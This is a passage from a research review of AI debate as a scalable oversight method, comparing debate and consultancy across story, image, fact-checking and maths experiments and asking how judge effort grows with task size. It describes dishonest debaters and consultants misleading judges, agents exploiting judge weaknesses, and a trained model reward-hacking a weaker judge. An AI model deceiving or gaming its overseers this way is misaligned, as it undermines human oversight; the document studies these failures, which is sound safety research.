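Two earlier studies of the same stories found no benefit from debate. In both, the judge could open the text for a limited time.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for one answer each in up to 500 characters and to support it with one to three excerpts from a story. The judges were 194 online workers who had the whole story on the screen but only 90 seconds per question, enough to read perhaps 400 of its 5,000 words at an ordinary speed. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts for both answers, and some also saw both the excerpts and the arguments.

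| What the judge saw | Accuracy, by how researchers chose the wrong answer | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 62.5–70.2% | 69 seconds |
| Story and excerpts | 72.3–74.0% | 54 seconds |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 67.7–71.7% | 57 seconds |

The excerpts made judges faster and more accurate. Clicking an excerpt took the judge to its place in the story, so the excerpt worked as a pointer, like the gate number in cross-examination. The arguments added a few seconds but did not improve accuracy. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a survey said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

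Rebuttals might have helped, since neither writer had replied to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and excerpts, 72.8% when they also had arguments, and 72.2% when they had counter-arguments as well. These differences are not statistically significant. In a pilot, the better judges spent a median of 56 seconds on the second stage, so the extra round added about a minute of reading without improving accuracy.

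Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for why their result differed from those of earlier studies. Their debates could always go on for another round, so debaters had to expect a reply to every claim. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also could not see the story, whereas judges in the earlier studies could, and may have learned more by skimming it than by reading the arguments. All three conditions changed at once, so it isn't clear which mattered.

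The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus excerpts with excerpts alone. Michael and colleagues compared two debaters with one consultant and had no condition with excerpts alone. Debate could therefore be better than consultancy even if a judge would do just as well with a good set of excerpts and no arguments.

### Language models as debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. In their main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies ran for three rounds, with at most 900 words in total.

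| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story itself. It scored low in consultancy partly because it was gullible. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) points out that the model agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that always agrees is right exactly half the time, because the consultant argues for the correct answer in half the cases.

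Fleming's small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, supports the result for debate. Fleming ran the same code on 40 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and no selection among drafts. The judge was right on 16 questions with no help, 33 after a debate and 34 when it could read the story. In consultancy, the judge was right on 13 of the 40 questions with a dishonest consultant and 39 with an honest one. This averages 65%, so the 57.5% in Fleming's table seems to be an error.

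The main experiment of Khan and colleagues can't show how effort varies, because every transcript had the same limit. Three of their side experiments did vary the amount of reading or judging on stories of about the same length:

- With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, debates of up to six rounds were no more accurate than shorter ones. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly worse after two.
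- In a pilot with human judges (32 questions, 578 judgments), debaters wrote either 80–110 words per argument or 300–350. The long version meant more than three times as much reading. Yet in all the human experiments with GPT-4 debaters and fixed transcripts, whatever the length, accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%.
- Combining the verdicts of several people who had judged the same question raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. With six judges, this means reading up to 5,400 words in total, about as much as one person would read by going through the story.

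The experiments with rounds and argument length suggest that the judges had more text than they needed. One round of debate, about 200 words, was enough for GPT-4-Turbo to reach its best performance. To find the smallest sufficient budget, an experimenter would have to start lower, perhaps with a single quotation from each side. In a survey of 16 human judges, however, none said that they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful.

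### Evidence mattered more than rebuttal

Khan and colleagues also separated quotations from arguments, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate when it saw only the quotations, less accurate when it saw both, and least accurate when it saw only the arguments. Parrish and colleagues found the same pattern in people who could look at the story. In both studies, the excerpts helped the judge, and the arguments around them helped the dishonest side.

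Arnesen and colleagues tested the value of rebuttal more directly. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to win debates before a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained to judge. They also tested double consultancy, in which the judge reads the case for each answer side by side but neither consultant sees the other's. The judge was right 77% of the time in debate, 75% in double consultancy and 68% in ordinary consultancy. Most of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy thus came from showing the judge both sides, and at most two points came from letting the debaters respond to each other. Debates with one turn, which allow no rebuttal, were as accurate as debates with two.

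Cross-examination, which is supposed to keep the judge's work logarithmic, depends on Bob's reply to Alice. In double consultancy Bob never sees Alice's case, yet the judge does almost as well as in debate. Cross-examination therefore seems to have contributed little in these experiments, which makes them hard to use as a test of the theory.

Better debaters might make more use of it. Michael and colleagues had judges rate how well debaters engaged with their opponent's arguments, from 1 to 5. Human debaters scored 2.5 and GPT-4 scored 1.6.

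By the end of training, the debaters in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment used 96% more quoted words than at the start, so judges had more evidence to read even though the stories had not become longer. Judges also became four percentage points more accurate. An experimenter comparing short and long texts must therefore use equally skilled debaters for both, or a difference in skill could look like an effect of length.

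All of these models are several generations old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of what current models would achieve. GPT-4 often wasted space by quoting excerpts the judge had already seen. These repeats made up 35% of the quotation in its debates, compared with 3% for people. Newer models would probably choose evidence better, both as honest and as dishonest debaters.

Later work has kept the task but has mostly studied questions other than judge effort. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses QuALITY with a judge who sees only the transcript, and measures the debaters' win rate and the judge's accuracy. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers behind the human debates cites the reliance on a single domain as a caveat.

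### What checked quotations leave out of the count

The software used by Khan and colleagues checks a quotation by searching the story for the exact string, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marks the quotation as verified if it finds the string and as unverified if it doesn't. They told judges to trust only verified quotations, and Kenton and colleagues gave their judges the same instruction. Most judges seem to have relied heavily on the system. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they based their decisions mostly on quotations.

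Checking quotations with software gives the judge true evidence with almost no effort by the judge, whereas debate query complexity counts every inspection, including the bits that tell the judge where to look. Specifying a position takes 15 bits in a story of 27,700 characters and 25 bits in one a thousand times as long, while the passage itself can stay the same length. The position is the part of the judge's work that has to grow with the text, and in these experiments the software finds it.

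If someone repeated the human debates with texts a thousand times as long and judges still read about 1,000 characters of quotation, that would be good news for anyone who wants to use debate. It would not confirm logarithmic growth, because the predicted growth is about ten bits per quotation, and a count of quoted characters does not include those bits. The software's own work might grow in proportion to the text, but a computer can search even a very long text quickly.

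No study seems to have run the same judged debates with and without the verification marks. The closest is the condition in which Khan and colleagues allowed only arguments, but this removed the quotations as well as the marks. They expect that without verification, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who had never seen the text would have no way of noticing.

*LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (2024) describes a similar check in a related task. Its system uses a debate-style method to rank papers for a literature review, and checks that the sentences a model extracts occur in a paper's abstract. Without the check, the rankings became slightly but significantly worse. The effect could be much larger in debates where one side is trying to win with a false answer.

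A "verified" mark shows only that the quoted words are in the text, which may do little to settle which answer is right. In one example from the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, the question is what an alien ship is mainly concerned about. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same passage, where the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. One writer took it at face value, while the other argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters.

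The best reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that. A judge could confirm it only by searching the whole story, which takes more work the longer the story is. In a debate, the judge can instead challenge the other side to quote a mention of bounty hunters, and treat a failure to do so as evidence that there is none. This reduces the judge's work in the way the theory relies on. But if the story does mention bounty hunters, the judge depends on a debater to find the passage.

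Consultancy has no opponent to do this. Wrong verdicts there were often due to the judge failing to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52% of wrong verdicts in the study by Michael and colleagues and 74% in the study by Khan and colleagues.

Debate shifts the work of finding evidence from the judge to the honest debater, who may also fail at it. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the debates with a wrong verdict, the honest debater had used the evidence badly, usually by choosing weak quotations. A longer text gives the honest debater more to search and the opponent more sentences to quote out of context. If judges still saw the same amount of quoted text, their accuracy could fall even though all the quotations were genuine.

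## Experiments that fix how much evidence the judge gets

In the story debates, how much quoted text the judge saw depended on the debaters' habits and on when the judge chose to stop. Other experimenters have fixed the amount of evidence, for example at four pixels or five questions, and measured how often the right answer wins. These experiments come closest to testing the theory, because debate query complexity is itself the smallest amount of evidence that is enough. The judge's patience also matters much less when the experimenter sets the amount.

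The main experiments of this kind varied the judge's evidence budget, the strength of the debaters or the judge's training. They all kept the task the same size, so they can't show how the smallest sufficient budget grows as tasks get larger.

### Four or six pixels of a handwritten digit

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran debates about images from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two programs see the digit, and one argues for the correct label while the other argues for a wrong one. The judge, a small neural network, sees only the pixels that the debaters reveal. The debaters take turns revealing one pixel each, up to a total of four or six, and the judge picks whichever of the two labels fits those pixels better. Debaters cannot lie about a pixel, but they can choose pixels that mislead. They choose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations of the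 game and using the judge to score the outcomes.

The judges had learned to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels before the debates and did not change during them. Each budget had its own judge. The table gives the percentage of images on which the right label won.

| Pixels | Random pixels | Debate, lie can change | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
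| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

In the last column, the dishonest debater had to name its wrong label at the start. In the middle column, it could switch from one wrong label to another, because it won if the judge guessed any wrong label.

Increasing the number of pixels from four to six raised accuracy by 11.2 points when the pixels were random, but by only 3.7 points in debates with a fixed lie. The gain was smaller in debate because the judge was already far more accurate with four well-chosen pixels than with six random ones. But this is partly because accuracy had less room to rise. The two extra pixels removed 25% of the errors in debate and 22% with random pixels, so by that measure they helped about equally.

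The judge also chooses among ten digits in the random-pixel column but between only two in the fixed-lie column. The middle column keeps all ten digits, so it is the fairer comparison with random pixels. In that column the extra pixels added 14.7 points, more than they added with random pixels. The flat curve therefore seems to depend on making the dishonest debater commit to one lie. One reason, according to Irving and colleagues, is that a claim fixed in advance leaves the honest debater fewer arguments to cover.

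*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* suggests checking whether a debate favours the truth by swapping who goes first. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably unreliable. When the judge saw four pixels and the dishonest debater could change its lie, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time moving first and 68.4% moving second. When the lie was fixed in advance, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%, so commitment also made the order of play matter much less.

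The kind of evidence mattered as well as the amount. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest debater could have refuted an 8 by showing a blank pixel where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules let debaters show only pixels with ink.

Every image had 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the experiment covers two budgets at one task size. Enlarging the same digits to 56 × 56 would also pad the task, because each pixel's position would take two more bits to state but the digit would be no harder to recognise.

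### Showing evidence without making claims

The debaters in the digit game can only name a label and reveal pixels, whereas the cross-examination that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse needs claims that the opponent can dispute. This difference affects how fast the judge's work should grow with task size.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* models the pixel game mathematically, with each debater revealing one true fact per round. *N* rounds are always enough if the answer depends on *N* facts, but the verdict after *N* rounds can be as wrong as possible if it depends on *N* + 1. So in the worst case, the evidence the judge needs grows in direct proportion to the number of relevant facts.

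Suppose the question is whether all 1,000 lamps in a building are on, and they are. If debaters can only show lamps, the honest one has to show all 1,000, while the opponent can show something irrelevant. If the rules instead make the opponent name a lamp that is off, the judge reads a ten-bit lamp number and checks one lamp. Now suppose the question is whether the number of lit lamps is even. A judge who has seen 999 lamps may still know nothing about the answer, because the last lamp can change it. But if one debater has to state how many lamps are lit in each half of the building, the other can narrow the dispute to one lamp in ten halvings.

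An experiment with pixels alone could therefore find linear growth without contradicting the theory. Irving and colleagues also built a game that allows claims. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, argue about it in ordinary language and may reveal one pixel each. If Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye and Bob knows that the pixel there is not green, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he in effect concedes that it is green. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and published no formal results, but they found it extremely hard to lie to a judge when both debaters knew how to play. The evidence budget can be tiny in this game because the judge relies mostly on the argument, so a researcher would have to count the words the judge reads as well as the pixels.

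### Four cells out of 36

In August 2026, researchers published an improved version of the digit experiment that compares debate with consultancy. They used three image collections with ten classes each: digits, clothing (FashionMNIST), and photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They also made a "whitened" version of each collection, which removes the simplest statistical differences between classes. They divided every image into 36 cells, and the judge always saw four.

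Unlike the 2018 debaters, the agents choose their own answers. A consultant names a class and reveals the four cells that best support it. In debate, one agent names a class and reveals two cells, and an opponent reveals two more to lower the judge's confidence in that class. The main measure is how often the named class is correct, since that class is the answer a user would get.

The researchers first used a frozen judge trained on random cells. They varied the agents' strength by having each agent rank its options and pick at random from the best few. The strongest agent always takes its best option, and the weakest reveals cells at random. All figures are percentages.

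| Images | Judge, random cells | Judge, ideal cells | Weakest agent | Strongest consultant | Strongest debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6 | 99.2 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0 | 99.7 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7 | 90.5 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.5 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6 | 96.8 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3 | 70.2 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
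| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0 | 67.4 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

A helper picks the ideal cells, the four that best support the label a classifier gives after seeing the whole image. With these cells, the judge is right 99.2% of the time on MNIST, the same as the classifier, so four cells are enough in principle. But this best-case accuracy also reflects how easily the judge can be swayed, because for many images a different four cells would lead it to a wrong class.

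As consultants became stronger, they found more of these misleading combinations. On the whitened digits, the share of correct answers fell from 94.7% to 72.0%. In debate, the share stayed between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its starting level.

The researchers think debate helped here mainly by preventing the agent from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The combinations that fool the judge are rare, and an opponent who controls two of the four cells can break them up. The theory describes a different mechanism, in which the opponent finds a flaw that the judge could not have found alone. If that mechanism had been at work, debate should have done much better than the weakest agent, but with equally strong debaters it never beat that agent by more than 2.9 points.

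The weakest agent is a demanding comparison, however, because its answer relies on far more than four cells. It names the class that the judge favours on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four, which together cover the whole image. The stronger agents also consult the judge's scores many times before they move. None of these consultations count towards the evidence budget. They take almost no compute when the judge is a small neural network, but no person could give that many verdicts on one image, so debaters facing a human judge would need a model of that person.

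A much larger experiment found a similar effect of debate on a frozen judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. When the model trained alone, it soon learned to get wrong solutions accepted by the judge. When it also trained as a critic of its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%.

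That experiment also needed a word limit. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but sometimes stopped the critic from explaining a real error properly.

### Judges trained for the game

According to the image study, a frozen judge is a poor test of the theory, which assumes that the judge lacks only computing power. A judge that has seen only random cells treats carefully selected cells as if they were random. The study therefore trained a new judge for each arrangement, using the cells that the agents revealed and the correct labels.

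Debate then lost its advantage. On MNIST, consultancy selected the right class 95.8% of the time, compared with 92.6% for two-turn debate under the rule that the opponent only criticises. In these runs the judge saw the cells but not the class the agent had named. When it saw both, the gap nearly closed: consultancy scored 94.4%, and two-turn debate scored between 93.4% and 94.1%, depending on the scoring rule. The judge had learned to almost always accept the agent's answer, and lowered its confidence just often enough that the agent gained nothing by lying.

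Irving and colleagues had kept their judge frozen because training it alongside the debaters requires knowing the right answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody knows them. Training the judge does let researchers test whether the exchange between debaters adds anything once the judge understands the game. A frozen judge is closer to a person who has never judged a debate, though people can also practise on questions with known answers.

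Some details of the rules changed the results more than the choice between debate and consultancy did. Under one rule, both debaters named a class before revealing any cells. They often named the same class, so neither had anything to gain from showing informative cells. The budget was again four cells, but they contained much less useful information. The first agent's class was still right about 94% of the time, but a judge that saw only the cells was right 58% of the time, no better than with random cells.

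Debates in which the players took turns revealing one cell also did worse than debates in which each player revealed two at once. With the claim visible, the single-cell debates reached only 88–89% on MNIST. The researchers have no clear explanation, but their search method may be partly responsible, because with trained judges each player considered only six randomly sampled cells per turn. With the frozen judge, the players examined every possible move, and the two formats were almost equal.

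The researchers also tested a minimal form of argument by letting the agents attach one bit to each revealed cell. The bits changed accuracy by about one point at most, and mostly repeated the class that the agent had already named. But four bits are too few to state the position of one of 36 cells, so this result is weak evidence about cross-examination.

The number of cells never varied, so the study doesn't show how the evidence budget grows with task size. It does show that comparing tasks made from different material could be misleading. With 36 cells, the same budget and the strongest debaters in both cases, the agent was right 95% of the time on digits and 40% on whitened photographs. If an experimenter used digits as the small task and photographs as the large one, most of the difference in accuracy would have nothing to do with size.

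### Questions to a fact-checking model

In an experiment from April 2026, the budget was a number of questions. The experimenter had a language model write page-length descriptions of three invented worlds, covering their politics, history and unresolved problems. The model also wrote 106 questions that required combining several facts. One was whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, read the description and argued for opposite answers, making three statements each.

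The judge read the debate but not the description. It could then ask a limited number of questions to a fact-checking model that had the description. Each question had to ask whether the description supported an assertion, and the model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judge was either the same 70B model as the debaters or an 8B model. The table shows the percentage of debates that the dishonest debater won.

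| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 26.1 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 0.0 | not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few questions than with none. The dishonest debater won 6 of 318 debates when the larger judge could ask no questions, and 28 when it could ask one. The transcripts were the same, so the debaters' arguments cannot explain the difference, and it is too large to plausibly be chance. The smaller judge's increase, from 59 to 68, could be chance.

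The experimenter read the cases that a judge got right without asking questions but wrong after asking some, and found two main causes. In about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, the fact-checker wrongly answered "no", and the judge lost confidence in the honest side. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid and mentioned no dispute, but the fact-checker answered "no".

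About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes came from asking the fact-checker about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The fact-checker correctly confirmed the statement, and the judge took the confirmation as support for the wrong answer. Checked quotations have a similar problem, since they can be genuine without settling the question.

With one question, a single misleading answer can decide the verdict. More questions give the judge a chance to notice that an answer doesn't fit the others, which may be why the larger judge improved again at five questions. This judge was also already right in 98% of the debates without any evidence, so even a fairly reliable fact-checker had few errors to correct and could do more harm than good.

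There were no dishonest wins with 20 questions, but this result comes from only 39 debates, all with the larger judge. If the true rate of dishonest wins were still 1.9%, as with no questions, a sample of 39 would contain none about half the time. Even a true rate of 7% would occasionally produce this result. The figures therefore don't establish that 20 questions are better than none. The experimenter could not test the smaller judge with 20 questions because long series of questions produced more text than it could handle.

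In cross-examination, the opponent chooses what the judge checks, and the lookup always returns the true bit. In this experiment, the judge had to choose for itself, and lookups sometimes returned wrong answers. The result shows what can happen when a judge uses its lookups without guidance. The experiment would be closer to the theory if each debater chose one of the other side's claims for the judge to check.

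Ordinary fact-checking systems have the same difficulty using evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on 293 claims, with at most eight passages of evidence per claim. When the collection of texts was small, a single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. More elaborate searches needed two to nine times as many calls to the model but did not consistently improve the verdicts. The system wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that were clearly true or false, even though it had the complete evidence for 33 of them.

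One of these claims was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to their country's prosperity. The system found the sentence that refutes it, and in its written reasoning the model concluded that the claim was false. But the model entered "supported" as its verdict, and an automatic check found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Another search could not have helped, because the system had already found the refuting sentence. More evidence improves a verdict only if the judge asks about the right thing and reads the answer correctly.

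### What it would take to vary the size of the task

An older experiment did limit the evidence while using texts of different lengths, but it included no arguments. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) had competing programs pick sentences from a passage, each to support a different answer to an exam question. The judge, an early language model trained on passages of about ten sentences, saw between 6 and 12 of the chosen sentences.

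| What the judge saw | Short passages (12 sentences or fewer) | Long passages (27 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| Sentences chosen by competing programs | 57.7% | 50.2% |
| Random sentences | 49.2% | 44.7% |

When passages became about three times as long, accuracy fell by 7.5 points if the judge read only sentences chosen by competing agents, compared with 13.3 points if it read everything. Competition seems to have prevented some of the loss in accuracy on longer passages. But the questions about long passages may have been harder, since even a judge trained on passages of all lengths lost 4.7 points. Perez and colleagues also reported only the best result from the sentence budgets they tried, so these figures don't show how many more sentences the longer passages needed.

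A fixed evidence limit can also become too low when the collection being searched grows. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced their small collections with the full ones, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points with the same eight-passage limit. They used no debaters, so it is unclear whether opponents with a stake in the answer would have found the missing evidence.

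Larger tasks in the digit game could be sheets of 4, 16 or 64 digits with a question about all of them, such as how many are sevens. The debaters would need to be able to make claims about parts of the sheet, as in the prime-counting game. Otherwise the judge might have to see some of every digit, and the evidence would grow in proportion to the sheet. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) instead uses circuits of various sizes that combine many partial views of one digit by majority vote, so the size of the computation is known exactly. But the views are random, not chosen by debaters, and the verifier could estimate the majority on its own by sampling about as many views as the protocol requires.

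The image study could use scenes with more objects and a larger grid, with several cell budgets for each size. Its judges would need retraining for every combination of size and budget, and the experimenter would have to confirm that each judge is equally good at recognising a single object. If the judge for the largest scenes were less well trained, it would need more cells for that reason alone.

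The descriptions of the invented worlds would have to grow from one page to ten and then a hundred, along with the number of facts needed to answer each question. The budgets should include values between 5 and 20, with hundreds of debates at each. The fact-checker, which already made mistakes with one page, would also have to read the longer descriptions. The experimenter should therefore measure its error rate at every length, or replace it with a table of facts that a program can look up without error.

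## How the type of task changes what the judge must check

The judges in the story debates, the pixel games and the invented worlds all lacked information that the debaters had, and showing them the source would have removed most of that disadvantage. Researchers also want to use debate on problems where the judge can see everything and still cannot tell who is right, such as whether a long proof is valid.

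### Missing information and missing ability

In a hidden-text task, the judge lacks information, and a single quotation can settle the dispute. If the debaters disagree about whether a story's captain survives and one quotes the description of the captain's funeral, the judge needs no special skill to decide. The amount of text revealed is a reasonable measure of effort because reading it is most of the judge's work.

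In a visible-problem task, the judge can see the whole problem from the start but lacks the ability to solve it. The judge's effort goes into following the reasoning, and a 150-word argument that takes a specialist thirty seconds may take a beginner half an hour with pencil and paper. A count of revealed text would be zero for every debate, so an experimenter has to count steps, minutes or reasoning tokens.

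Direct answering is also a much stronger baseline when the judge can see the problem. A judge can try to solve a maths problem alone, but can only guess at questions about a story they have never seen, so almost any genuine evidence about the story helps. Debate is only worthwhile if the judge does better with it than they would have done alone in the same time.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Until 2024, most of the evidence on debate between language models came from the QuALITY stories. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested whether the results held elsewhere. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, and each question had two possible answers.

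| Task | Material | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Stories of about 5,000 tokens | Question |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | Question |
| GPQA-extractive | Very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation as the hidden text | Question |
| GPQA | The same science questions without the explanation | Whole problem |
| MMLU | School and college exam questions | Whole problem |
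| GSM8KQA | School maths, with short programs as answers | Whole problem |
| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles, with chains of reasoning as answers | Whole problem |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat popular falsehoods | Whole problem |
| MMMU | College questions with images | Whole problem |

GPQA appears twice because the expert's explanation turns an ability gap into something closer to an information gap. A debater who has the explanation can quote the expert's reason, rather than having to work out the chemistry and relying on the judge to follow it.

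Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultants. Debates lasted three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn, and the model chose the most persuasive of four drafts for each turn. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, the only one of the four that could read images.

Debate beat consultancy on both the hidden-text tasks and the visible text-only ones. The paper is inconsistent about the image task. Its main text calls consultancy significantly worse than the alternatives, but an appendix lists this task as an exception to the gap between debate and consultancy. Debate compared much less favourably with direct answering, in which the judge had no access to any hidden text.

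| Judge | Debate against direct answering, hidden text | Debate against direct answering, visible text-only problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The last row separates the two gaps most clearly, because Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself and so was as capable as the debaters in both columns. Debate helped Pro 1.5 when it lacked the text and hurt it when it could see the whole problem. On the image task, where Pro 1.5 was the only judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

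Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, since both were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. On visible problems, debate helped these two judges little or not at all. On the hidden-text tasks, all four judges did best when they could read the article. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on hidden-text tasks but made little difference on visible ones, presumably because a judge who can see the problem relies less on what the debaters say.

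### One round or three

Kenton and colleagues also cut the debates and consultancies from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on accuracy. With two debaters and 150 words per turn, this reduces the judge's reading from at most 900 words to at most 300. The extra 600 words apparently improved accuracy very little, although with only 128 questions per task, a difference of several points on a single task could have gone undetected.

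Judge effort may still vary with question size in visible-problem tasks. The researchers did not group the questions by size, so the result describes the average question in each collection. They also measured only accuracy, and by default the judges answered without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers asked for written reasoning, the extra effort left accuracy the same or lowered it. They suspect that weak judges relied on their own poor reasoning and ignored the debaters' better arguments.

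The researchers read 24 debates that Pro 1.5 had misjudged. In 11 of the 12 from PrOntoQA, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. These puzzles come close to meeting the conditions for cross-examination, because the reasoning has explicit steps and the wrong answers contain statements with "is" changed to "is not" or the reverse. The debaters could narrow the dispute to one step, but the judge still got that step wrong. In half of the 12 TruthfulQA debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater read it in a way that suited its answer, so there was no false step for the judge to find.

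In another comparison, the consultant or one of the debaters argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was correct on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of visible text-only questions and 71% of image questions. A judge who always agreed would score the same percentages with no effort, so the judge's work matters mainly on the remaining questions. Judges were far more likely to notice a wrong choice in debate, where an opponent argued against it, than in consultancy, though they also rejected somewhat more of the correct choices.

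These models are now several generations old, and they had no training in debate. Kenton and colleagues suggested that extra rounds might become useful once debaters learned to attack each other's claims. That seems to have happened in their 2026 training experiment on visible maths problems. The model learned to fool a weaker judge sooner, but adding a rebuttal to the critic's objections made up for this. The rebuttal was at most 150 words long, so it gave the judge little extra to read. On code and logic problems, however, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found no measurable loss from removing rebuttals, and Elasky and Nakasako found that judges did just as well with all the speeches removed.

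### Disputed facts have no natural size

Some questions, such as disputed medical claims, fit neither description well. The judge can read the whole claim but lacks both the relevant studies and the training to assess them, and may already have a firm opinion. Michael and colleagues warned that they had not tested debate on judges with strong views or on politically charged questions.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people as judges for such a test, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued as debater or consultant and could cite reference sources. Each session had three rounds, in which the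 judge could ask questions, and took about 11 minutes on average. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate finished ten points ahead of consultancy, but 1.8 points of that gap existed before the sessions began. Among sceptical judges, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Much of debate's advantage came from judges switching less often from a correct answer to a wrong one. Among mainstream judges, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. When a consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started out right, the judge ended up right only about half the time.

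The 448 debate sessions took about 82 hours and produced a net gain of about 31 correct judgments. Each additional correct judgment therefore took more than two and a half hours of human time.

These claims have no natural measure of size, so it is hard to say how the judge's effort would grow with it. Word count doesn't work, since a claim longer than the 16-word one about masks could easily be simpler to settle. Counting the relevant studies doesn't work either, since one large trial can decide a question that a hundred weak studies leave open. The time an expert needs depends on what the expert has already read. Every session had three rounds, so the judges could not use more rounds on harder claims. The study is good evidence that debate beats consultancy on such claims, but it doesn't show how effort changes with size.

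The same is true of a newer experiment with stronger debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge read at most about 600 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and did not improve after consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Accuracy started low because the researchers deliberately arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic.

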